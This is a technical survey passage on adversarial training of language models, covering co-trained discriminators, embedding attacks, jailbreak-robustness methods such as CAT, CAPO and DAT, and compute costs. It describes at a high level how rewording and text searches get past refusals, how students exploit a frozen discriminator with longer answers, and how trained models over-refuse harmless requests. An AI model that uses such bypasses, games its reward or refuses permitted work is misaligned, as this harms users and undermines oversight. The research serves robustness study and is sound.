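A pretrained discriminator can also learn to tell real examples from generated ones too easily, as Wu and colleagues found with their method, SGALM. They used one Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters as both generator and discriminator. The model generated new examples in the style of a training set. They then asked it whether an example was real or fake, and used its probability for the word "Real" as the discriminator's score. Before training, real examples scored 0.99 on average and generated ones 0.985. After one round, real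 examples still averaged above 0.9, but generated ones fell below 0.2. The discriminator gave similarly high scores to real examples it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised the training set, as BigGAN's had.

In an image GAN, a discriminator with such a lead could have left the generator with too little gradient to learn from. Wu and colleagues avoided this by standardising the scores within each batch of generated examples, much as GRPO does. The model kept improving and reached 72.7% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 68.6% after fine-tuning. They saw no collapse in diversity, but their evidence is limited: 28% of the generated maths problems began with "A bakery", but only 1.25% with "A bakery makes cupcakes", and the untrained model's output showed similar patterns. They leave improving stability to future work.

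GAD's warm-up addresses the same imbalance. With both warm-ups, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8. Without the student's warm-up it scored 49.7, probably because the discriminator could easily separate its early answers from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from standard distillation. In that case the student had already trained once on the teacher's answers, but the discriminator started from the original model, and its feedback was too poor to improve the student further. Chi and colleagues give no error bars for these differences. Doubling the discriminator's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not help this student, which scored 50.5.

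VARL controls the balance more directly. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the generator starts. After that, the discriminator takes a step only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%. It also trains only on answers that pass the verifier, so it can't succeed just by spotting wrong answers. A replay buffer supplies its examples, half from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones.

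Damani and colleagues also chose a reward with an upper limit. If a certain kind of story is 1,000 times as common among the human stories as among the model's, the best discriminator gives it D = 0.999, which is also the model's reward for writing one. Two common alternatives, the logarithm and the square root of D/(1 − D), would give 6.9 and 31.6, so one rare story could dominate a training step. In VARL, the logarithm would also be negative whenever D is below one half, so a correct answer could earn less than a wrong one.

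### Which safeguards made a difference

The table shows the results from several of the papers when parts of the method were removed one at a time. It includes APRM, in which Juneja and colleagues set a copy of Llama that writes errors against another copy that acts as a judge.

| Method and measure | Part removed | Full method | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, 1.5B, maths accuracy | Replay buffer | 41.3% | 35.4% |
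| RARO, 1.5B, maths accuracy | Critic's written reasoning | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| RARO, 1.5B, maths accuracy | Comparison with the expert's answer | 41.3% | 36.9% |
| RARO, 1.5B, maths accuracy | Option to declare a tie | 41.3% | 38.6% |
| GAD, 3B, GPT-4o rating | Pairwise loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| APRM, 8B, accuracy of a model it guides | Bonus for varied outputs | 85.2% | 80.9% |
| APRM, 8B, accuracy of a model it guides | Optimistic updates | 85.2% | 79.2% |
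| APRM, 8B, accuracy of a model it guides | Both of these | 85.2% | 78.4% |

Once the model writes as well as the expert, a critic that reads one answer at a time has to guess, so the rewards it gives the model become random. Cai and colleagues observed instability in this situation. RARO addresses this by having the critic compare the model's answer with the expert's, earning 1 for identifying the expert's or a smaller reward for calling a tie. If a tie earns 0.55, one of the values they tested, the critic earns more on average by calling a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The model then gets a steady reward for a tie instead of an arbitrary 0 or 1.

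The optimistic updates in APRM target the rotation itself. An ordinary step follows the current gradient, F(z_t), where z_t stands for both players' parameters. An optimistic step adds the latest change in the gradient, as a forecast of where the opponent is heading:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

In the xy game with η = 0.1, ordinary simultaneous steps spiral outwards. Optimistic steps, without any penalty, reduce the distance from the solution to about 0.6 of its starting value after 100 steps and 0.006 after 1,000. Juneja and colleagues' training only partly matches this scheme, because their two models update in turn rather than simultaneously.

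Like RARO and VARL, APRM uses replay, training the judge on errors from past versions of its opponent as well as the current one. Replay is the safeguard with the best evidence, because Cai and colleagues observed a cycle and linked it to removing replay. The other results show that a component improved the final model, but the lower score without it could come from less informative feedback as easily as from unstable training. Juneja and colleagues, for example, attribute their gains to stability but report only final accuracies.

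### Does co-training cause instability or prevent reward hacking?

Co-training the discriminator both stabilizes and destabilizes training through the same feedback, but the experiments suggest that the stabilizing effect is usually larger. In GAD and in VARL's puzzle, the alternatives to a co-trained discriminator failed completely within a few hundred steps, while the co-trained versions had swings but mostly did not collapse. However, Damani and colleagues write that they reduced instability "through engineering effort but did not eliminate it".

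The case is weaker for long runs. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. A run that failed late could still get a good result, just as BigGAN's best models came from runs that later collapsed. The separate comparison with a frozen discriminator follows training over time, but it covers only one setting.

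Even the selected checkpoints had drifted toward longer answers. On the main test set, the GAD students' answers averaged 372 to 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 318 to 329 for students after standard distillation. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 263 tokens, compared with 149 for the teacher and 202 for the same model before training. A discriminator that could detect this difference should have discouraged it. Answers lengthened much less than they did under the frozen discriminator, but a judge that prefers longer answers would still count the change as an improvement. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

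VARL's runs were too short to reveal late failures. Each made a single pass through 15,000 to 25,000 examples at 128 prompts per step, or about 120 to 200 steps. GAD's frozen discriminator failed only after about 300 steps. BigGAN collapsed after hundreds of thousands of iterations, though these are not really comparable to VARL's steps.

The frozen discriminator in GAD was also easy to exploit because it had seen answers only from a single early version of the student. Juneja and colleagues instead trained their judge against an adapting opponent before freezing it. They then used it to reward Gemma-3-12B for sound reasoning steps, alongside a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% with the final-answer reward alone. The result doesn't show how long the frozen judge would have stayed reliable, but it suggests that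 a reward model can gain much of the benefit of an adversary before the main training starts, then stay fixed while the language model learns.

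## What happens when a language model is trained on worst-case inputs?

An adversary that alters inputs usually starts from scratch on every batch, so it is less likely than a discriminator to fall behind the model and start a cycle. Experiments with language models mostly support this. Training losses are rarely unstable, but the finished models often refuse harmless requests or resist only attacks like those used in training.

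### Perturbing the embeddings

The standard procedure applies Mądry and colleagues' attack on images to the token embeddings of a batch of text. It adds a small random vector δ, computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and moves δ uphill:

δ ← Π(δ + αg/‖g‖)

Here α is the step size, and Π keeps δ within a ball of radius ε. After K such steps the model takes one training step on the altered embeddings.

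In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call this adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can reach points that correspond to no word. This is true only if the ball is large enough. Replacing a word with a synonym may move its embedding well outside a small ball, so a model can withstand every perturbation within the ball and still fail on the synonym.

Each backward pass that computes g also gives the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over the K steps and updates the model once. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the model after every step of the attack, so δ is always computed against a slightly outdated model, which is a mild form of the lag that affects a trained opponent.

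Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 356 million parameters, on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. They repeated each run with five random seeds. One of the five FreeAT runs failed to converge on a task with 2,500 training examples, and one of the five runs with the standard attack failed on a task with 7,000. They mention no such failure for FreeLB. But they note that ordinary fine-tuning can be very unstable on these tasks, so two failed runs are only weak evidence that the adversary destabilizes training.

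Dropout caused a subtler problem. It switches off a different part of the network on each pass, so successive attack steps target different networks. FreeLB's median accuracy on the smaller task rose from 87.1% to 88.1% when the same part stayed off throughout an attack, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Scores varied by more than a point between seeds, so the one-point gain could be noise.

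FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are modest, but image classifiers usually lose accuracy on unaltered images when trained on worst-case inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet.

### SMART and ALUM

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, changed what the adversary maximises. Their training loss is

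L(θ) + λ · mean of max over δ of d(f(x + δ), f(x)) + μ · mean of d(f(x), f_old(x))

where f(x) is the model's output, f_old is a running average of its recent versions, and d measures how far two outputs differ (for classification, a KL divergence taken in both directions). The adversary looks for the small change that most alters the model's own answer, whatever the correct label is. The last term penalises the model for changing its answers too quickly.

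With BERT-base, SMART raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on the 2,500-example task. On the small task, accuracy was 70.8% without the adversarial term and 71.2% without the last term. Either term alone gave nearly the whole gain, so the adversarial term seems to have acted mainly as another regulariser there. It mattered more on MNLI, where accuracy fell to 84.8% without it. Jiang and colleagues credit their method with more stable training, but they compared accuracy, not how often runs fail.

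Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the same kind of adversary to pretraining. Their method, ALUM, trained a BERT-base model on Wikipedia for 500,000 ordinary steps and then 500,000 adversarial ones, each with a single attack step. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model scored 90.8, compared with 88.5 for ordinary pretraining and 89.6 for ordinary pretraining that ran for about as long as ALUM. ALUM also improved RoBERTa-large, which had stopped gaining from ordinary training. Another 100,000 steps with ALUM raised its MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, compared with 90.3% after the same number of ordinary steps.

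Liu and colleagues chose the two-stage schedule to save time, and found that it made SMART's last term largely unnecessary. They also raised the share of hidden words from 5% to 25% during pretraining because this made training more stable, but they don't link the instability to the adversary. They don't report trying to train adversarially from the first step. Their half a million adversarial steps are still a much longer test than the 70-minute OPT runs of Zhai and colleagues, although the largest model Zhai and colleagues used was bigger.

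### Training against harmful prompts

By 2024 the goal had shifted from accuracy to safety. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often find wording that gets past the refusal. To train against this, researchers pair each harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The inner problem is to find the alteration δ that makes ŷ most likely. The model then minimises

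log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ)

The first term, the "away" loss, makes the model less likely to give the harmful reply, and the second, the "toward" loss, makes it more likely to give the refusal.

The away loss, which is the log of the harmful reply's probability, has no minimum. Cutting that probability from 1 to e⁻⁵ (0.7%) lowers the loss by 5, and so does cutting it from e⁻⁵ to e⁻¹⁰, though the first cut matters far more for safety. A model can keep lowering the loss by refusing more and more requests, so every method needs a way to prevent this.

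Mazeika and colleagues published an early method of this kind, R2D2, in 2024. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues describe it in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* as the first adversarial training to make a language model robust to a variety of attacks. R2D2 searches for actual text to add to the prompt and reuses what it finds for several training steps. It also trains on ordinary conversations, which Mazeika and colleagues found necessary to stop the model from refusing everything.

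Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the text search with ten steps of embedding perturbation, which takes far less compute. Their first method, CAT, keeps the ordinary conversations. In early runs the away loss tended to dominate, and when it did, the models generally stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore added cut-offs that shrink either loss's gradient to a thousandth once that loss passes a set value. They also tried a bounded away loss, −log(1 − p(ŷ)), which R2D2's designers had suggested, but found no settings that made a model both robust and useful. The gradient of this bounded loss shrinks in proportion to p(ŷ), like the generator's gradient in the original GAN, which may partly explain the failure.

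The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version, p₀:

h = log[p(y | x + δ)/p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | x + δ)/p₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.25 the target is h = 2. The loss is then lowest when the odds of a refusal over the harmful reply, under attack, are e² or about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Going further raises the loss again, so the model has no incentive to keep moving towards refusal.

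CAPO also led to the clearest report of instability in this line of work. Xhonneux and colleagues found that giving the attacked prompt to p₀ as well made training unstable when they used the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rewards ever larger h. They don't describe what went wrong in those runs, but they suspect that p₀'s probabilities on the clean prompt are roughly the right ones to aim for. Attacking p₀ would also change the baseline at every step, because δ changes.

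The table gives results for three models. The attack is an automated search for text to append to the prompt. The harmless requests are 40 everyday tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Measure | Before | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Attack success | 70% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, 2B | MMLU | 38.9% | 38.3% | 37.5% |
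| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Attack success | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | Harmless requests answered | 97.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | MMLU | 69.4% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | Attack success | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Mistral, 7B | Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Mistral, 7B | MMLU | 54.3% | 50.7% | 54.1% |

The robustness came from the attacks used during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without those attacks, the attack success rate fell by only 2.5 points.

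The exact trade-off is harder to reproduce. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained Mistral-7B with CAPO. Their model answered 97.5% of the harmless requests, but the same type of attack succeeded 55% of the time. The original paper has a placeholder, "X", where it should give β for this model, so the two runs may well have used different settings.

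### Over-refusal and lost ability

R2D2's 7-billion-parameter model shows how easily over-refusal can escape notice. The text search it trained against never succeeded on the test prompts, compared with a 75% success rate against a comparable model without adversarial training. The R2D2 model also scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 61.7% against 60.3%. But it answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, which Xhonneux and colleagues had phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in the training data. The model had partly learned to refuse this sentence pattern, so it refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. Polite wording also got it to comply with harmful requests.

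The standard MMLU test did not detect this because it omits the formatting that marks a conversation with a user. With that formatting added, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. A model of the same size trained with CAT refused 217, and the version without adversarial training refused none.

Models did lose ability at extreme settings. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different attack strengths and values of β, and the MMLU scores ranged down to zero. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the worst model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Its output quality collapsed because of a badly chosen setting, and nothing suggests that this happened suddenly during a run that had been going well.

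### Attacks that the training data leave out

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that a better inner maximisation can help training find the worst change to a known prompt, but can't make up for whole kinds of prompt that training misses. Models that withstand optimised attacks may still comply when a prompt is simply reworded or translated, because the new version lies far outside any small ball around the training prompts.

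Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text from the rest. They give it a harmful reply, and it generates prompts that could have led to that reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were about to train. Training then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts for 20 or 40 steps, with no effective limit on the radius. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations protects the trained model's other abilities. With this penalty, Hu and colleagues could remove CAT's cut-offs, and the models became more robust.

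They compared DAT with CAT and three other methods, two of which are also forms of adversarial training. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed latent adversarial training (LAT) in two papers in 2024. It perturbs the activations in hidden layers instead of the embeddings. Dékány and colleagues introduced MixAT in 2025. It first rewrites the prompt or searches for text to add to it, then perturbs the embeddings of the result. It also trains on ordinary data.

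The table shows attack success on 100 harmful requests. "Written prompts" come from a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeded. XSTest measures how often a model complies with safe requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Text search | Written prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, before | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
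| with CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| with LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| with MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| with DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, before | 92% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| with CAT | 9% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| with MixAT | 5% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| with DAT | 5% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

CAT, LAT and MixAT all stopped the text search almost completely but did little against the written prompts. DAT did much better against the written prompts, but it trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that produced them, so the comparison favours it. The "any attack" result also favours DAT, because the written prompts account for most of the successful attacks.

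In one ablation, Llama 3 was trained on the diffusion prompts without any embedding attack. Written prompts then succeeded against it 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random misspellings and scramblings succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the embedding attack (the inner maximisation) to training cut the success rate of the misspelling attack to zero and raised that of written prompts to 32%. The quality of the training prompts also mattered, since training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of written-prompt attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective, at equal levels of compliance.

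Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk on their generated prompts is close to the true risk if the generator is accurate. The proof assumes that the loss never exceeds a fixed size, which clipping would guarantee. But the away and toward losses have no such limit, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that came closest to providing one.

On Llama 3, compliance on XSTest fell by about 20 points for all four methods in the table, while MMLU scores barely changed. The models refused more often but kept their knowledge. However, Hu and colleagues varied the KL penalty and the number of attack steps and found DAT settings that kept compliance near the original level and still matched the robustness of earlier methods to written prompts.

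### A second adversary that reweights the examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over a batch, so a few prompts on which the model is still vulnerable can get lost among many that it handles safely. Zhang and colleagues add a second adversary, in a method they call WARDEN, that shifts weight towards the prompts with the highest loss. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation over individual examples. The weights q may differ from uniform by at most a KL divergence of r, and the best choice for the adversary is

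qᵢ proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ))

where λ is zero or larger and enforces the limit r. At r = 0.1, a typical setting, the adversary can give one example in a batch of four at most 46% of the weight, up from 25%. At r = 0.8, the largest value they used in their main results, it can give 85%.

The constant κ comes from a penalty on changing the weights, which Zhang and colleagues include for numerical stability. Without it, the formula breaks down as λ approaches zero and all the weight goes to the single worst example. This is much like the worst-group algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Zhang and colleagues avoid that extreme by design, but they don't report a run without κ.

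WARDEN worked best where the original method had left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, adding it to CAPO cut average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr-7B, the same combination cut attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN cut attack success from 6.3% with CAT to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Adding WARDEN to MixAT on the same model improved both measures, cutting attack success from 3.1% to 1.3% and raising the share of harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%. The harmless test has only 40 requests, so small differences may be chance, but a 50-point fall is too large for that.

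The reweighting needs careful control. Zhang and colleagues got their best result on Mistral-7B by solving for λ at every step. With λ fixed at 5, attack success averaged 53.6%, which was worse than CAPO without reweighting. Robustness also declined when r rose much above 0.1, probably because a few hard prompts dominated training.

Their loss curves fall over time with occasional spikes, which they regard as typical of adversarial training. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues describe a loss that cycled or a run that diverged. However, there was little chance for either to happen, because CAT trained for only 780 steps and CAPO for 360, and both methods train small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. WARDEN's versions of CAT and CAPO use the same set-up.

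### Catastrophic overfitting

Image classifiers can abruptly lose their robustness when training uses a single large attack step instead of several small ones. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting in 2020. At first, the model resists both single-step and multi-step attacks. Then, within about one pass through the data, its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Training has distorted the loss surface so that one long step along the gradient lands at a point with low loss, although points with higher loss lie nearby. The training loss doesn't reveal the failure because it is computed with the single-step attack, which no longer finds those points.

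Several of the language model methods look vulnerable to this. SMART and ALUM both use one attack step, and Xhonneux and colleagues tried a one-step version of CAPO on Gemma. It reduced the success rate of the text search by 62.5 points, slightly more than the ten-step version did, with a similar drop in MMLU. A model that had overfitted to its own attack would probably have done worse. But they tested only one 2-billion-parameter model, at the end of training, with one attack. They also ran a more direct test, a 100-step attack on the embeddings within the training radius, and found that CAT and CAPO had made the models more resistant, but the main versions of those models had trained against ten steps.

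SMART and ALUM may have avoided instability simply because their perturbation radius was so small, at 0.00001. The loss is probably close to linear over that distance, so one step finds nearly the worst point.

FreeLB's experiments provide the nearest thing to a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. On one grammar task, Zhu and colleagues measured how much a 2,000-step attack could raise the loss around correctly classified sentences. For RoBERTa-large, the median rise was 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0128 after standard adversarial training, so adversarial training had made the model about 20 times more sensitive to the attack by this measure. With FreeLB, the rise was only 0.00014. All these numbers are small, and accuracy had not collapsed in the model given standard adversarial training. Still, Zhu and colleagues cite image research in which training on attacks with too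 few steps leaves a sharply curved loss surface, and a similar effect could explain the result. None of the language model experiments described here reproduced catastrophic overfitting, and only the one-step CAPO run comes close to testing for it.

### When best responses never settle

Solving the attack perfectly in every round does not guarantee convergence either. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for a linear classifier, one of the simplest models, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. In each round of their game, the adversary finds the worst change to the data for the current classifier, and the classifier then retrains fully on the changed data.

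A feature that averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other is informative, but an adversary that can move it by up to 0.02 can reverse its relationship to the class. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary lowers the first class's average to −0.01, and retraining makes the weight negative. The adversary then raises that average to +0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With many such features and enough regularisation, the classifier keeps using them and its weights never converge.

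A stable solution exists in which the adversary moves the average by exactly 0.01, to zero. The feature would then carry no information, and the classifier would ignore it. An attack that always uses its full budget never reaches this solution.

Balcan and colleagues simulated a task with one reliable feature and 2,000 weak ones. Alternating best responses produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Minimising a loss that included the formula for the worst attack produced one with 70% accuracy on both, the most the reliable feature allows. They then trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% for the alternating method and 80% for the direct one.

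When the classifier took only one gradient step per round, the difference almost vanished. The alternating method lost 10 points with two steps and almost 20 with three. Danskin's theorem predicts the one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising, because one gradient step against a fresh worst-case attack is a descent step on Φ, the worst-case loss. The alternating method does worse with more steps because the classifier keeps adapting to an attack that is no longer the worst one.

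FreeLB, SMART, ALUM, CAT, CAPO and DAT all compute a new attack for each model update, which is the safe case in this result. R2D2 is closer to the unsafe case because it trains for several steps on the same added text, and alternating long rounds of attack and retraining is closer still. None of the experiments above shows the flip-flop from Balcan and colleagues' proof in a language model, but a falling training loss would not rule it out. To check for it, researchers would have to save the model after each round and test whether attacks it had learned to resist start to work again.

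## How much compute does the inner maximisation add?

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. The forward pass, which turns the text into predictions, takes 2ND, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes 4ND, half to carry the gradient of the loss back through the layers and half to compute a gradient for each weight from it. This count ignores smaller computations, such as comparing every token with every other token in a long text.

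An adversary that alters the input doesn't need the weight gradients, so each of its steps takes about 4ND. If it takes K steps before each ordinary training step, the total cost relative to ordinary training is

(6ND + K × 4ND) / 6ND = 1 + 2K/3

This comes to 1.7 times for one attack step and 7.7 times for ten.

The usual rule of thumb counts every attack step as a full training step, so K attack steps multiply compute by K + 1, which is 2 times for K = 1 and 11 times for K = 10. The rule is accurate for code that computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them. It also fits CAT and CAPO, the embedding attack methods of Xhonneux and colleagues, because they train only small added matrices. Their ordinary training step computes hardly any weight gradients and takes only about 4ND, roughly the same as an attack step.

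The Pythia family of open language models illustrates what these multiples would mean for pretraining. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) puts pretraining compute at 1.8 × 10¹² operations per parameter. The table applies both rules to a 12-billion-parameter model, assuming GPUs that sustain 10¹⁴ operations a second. The last column shows how many tokens the model could train on within the original compute budget.

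| Training | Operations | GPU-hours | Tokens within the original budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 × 10²² | 60,000 | 300 billion |
| One attack step, 1 + 2K/3 | 3.6 × 10²² | 100,000 | 180 billion |
| One attack step, K + 1 | 4.3 × 10²² | 120,000 | 150 billion |
| Ten attack steps, 1 + 2K/3 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 460,000 | 39 billion |
| Ten attack steps, K + 1 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 660,000 | 27 billion |

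With ten attack steps and a fixed compute budget, the model would be trained on at most about three tokens per parameter, while a widely used guideline recommends about 20.

### Token search and embedding attacks

Attacks that search for actual text take far more compute than attacks on embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues timed their two methods against the token search in R2D2, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on one A100 GPU.

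| Measure | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attack | 2,565 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes per attack | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Training iterations | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per batch | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A gradient shows exactly how to move an embedding but only roughly which token would work best. R2D2 therefore makes about 500 forward passes for every backward pass, mostly to test candidate tokens. In an attack on the input, a forward pass and a backward pass each take about 2ND FLOPs. One R2D2 attack uses as much compute as about 860 ordinary training steps on the same prompt, compared with about 7 for CAT or CAPO.

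Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole R2D2 run used 299 times as much compute as their own training. This ratio matches CAPO's total, while CAT's total would give about 708. CAT therefore uses fewer passes than CAPO, but at 3.2 seconds per batch, its run takes 42 minutes and CAPO's takes 19. Because passes and run time rank the two methods differently, the comparison supports only a rough estimate of "hundreds of times".

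R2D2's own running time is also uncertain. At 1,567.8 seconds per batch, 2,000 iterations would take 36 days on one GPU. However, R2D2 makes only an eighth of the passes needed to run a new attack on every prompt at every iteration, presumably because it reuses its attacks, so four or five days may be a better estimate.

Zhang and colleagues describe MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's, but give no timings. The claim is plausible if MixAT rewrites most of its prompts once, before training. A new token search for every batch would add back much of the compute that R2D2 uses. Zhang and colleagues' own method, WARDEN, adds little compute because at each step it solves for a single number from losses the model has already computed, without another pass through the model.

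### "Free" and "fast" adversarial training

Researchers working on image classifiers found two ways to reduce the compute that the inner maximisation needs. One is "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which appeared as FreeAT in the RoBERTa experiments. It uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the model. Training repeats each batch m times but makes only 1/m as many passes through the data, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training.

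Repeating each example m times works well for image classifiers, which usually see the same images many times anyway. Language model pretraining often uses most of its text only once, so repeating examples leaves less variety in the training data. With m = 8, Pythia's training budget would cover 37.5 billion distinct tokens instead of 300 billion.

FreeLB also trains the model on the weight gradients from its attack steps. Calculating these gradients raises the compute per attack step from 4ND to 6ND, but FreeLB needs no separate training step. At K = 3, the two effects cancel, and FreeLB uses three times as much compute as ordinary training, the same as a standard attack with three steps.

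In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed "fast" adversarial training, which takes one large attack step from a random starting point. Going from ten steps to one cuts training compute by a factor of 4.6, according to the first formula, but risks catastrophic overfitting. If one-step CAPO's good result on Gemma holds for larger models, most of the compute used for ten-step attacks is unnecessary.

### Discriminators and group weights

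A discriminator has its own weights, so it needs full training steps. In GAD, a distillation method in which a student model generates eight answers to each prompt, the compute can be roughly counted by assuming that the student and discriminator have N parameters each. For each answer token, the student uses 2N operations to generate it and 6N to train on it. The reference model for the KL penalty uses another 2N, and scoring the answer with the discriminator takes 2N more. The total before training the discriminator is 12N, the same as with a frozen reward model of that size.

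Training the discriminator on the student's answer adds 6N FLOPs per token, and the discriminator must also process the teacher's answer. If the two answers are equally long, co-training raises total compute by 56% when the discriminator processes the teacher's answer once per prompt, or by 100% when it does so for each of the eight pairs. Running time probably increases by less, because GPUs generate text one token at a time much less efficiently than they train on it. Memory may be a tighter limit than compute, since the discriminator needs space for its own gradients and optimiser state.

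GAD takes at least 25 times as many operations as likelihood training on one answer per prompt. Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model would take 16 times as many, so most of the increase comes from generating and scoring several answers.

Group DRO only reweights losses that the model has already computed, so it needs no second network or extra passes, and Sagawa and colleagues therefore measured less than 5% extra running time. DoReMi uses group DRO on a small model to choose a larger model's data mixture, and its two small models took 8% as much compute as the main run.

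### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lets the adversary alter the model's weights instead of its input:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that still work well after small changes. Such flat solutions often do better on new data, although researchers still debate why. In practice, the adversary takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training then computes a second gradient at the altered weights and applies it to the original ones. Both gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so a step takes 12ND FLOPs and the K + 1 rule holds exactly.

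*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reports that fine-tuning with SAM gave better results at all four model sizes tested. SAM took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but an approximation reduced this to 1.2 times.

SAM has done worse in pretraining. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025), Singh, Mobahi and colleagues trained models on web text with SAM and with AdamW, the standard optimiser. The table shows the loss on unseen text after 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. The last two columns are their own variants of SAM.

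| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.08 | failed | failed | 3.05 |

SAM did slightly worse than AdamW at the three smaller sizes and used twice the compute per step. At 1.2 billion parameters, its calculations produced invalid numbers in both this test and a longer one, which is direct evidence that pretraining a language model with a min-max objective can be numerically unstable. Singh and colleagues fixed the problem in the shorter test by increasing the size of the perturbation gradually, and SAM then matched AdamW's 3.08. Preconditioned Functional-SAM didn't need this warm-up.

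According to Singh and colleagues, SAM performs poorly because a model can become less sensitive to weight changes just by becoming more confident. SAM is meant to reduce this sensitivity by making the model depend more smoothly on its weights. If the model gives two possible next words probabilities p and 1 − p, one part of the sharpness is proportional to p(1 − p). This falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, even if the model favours the wrong word.

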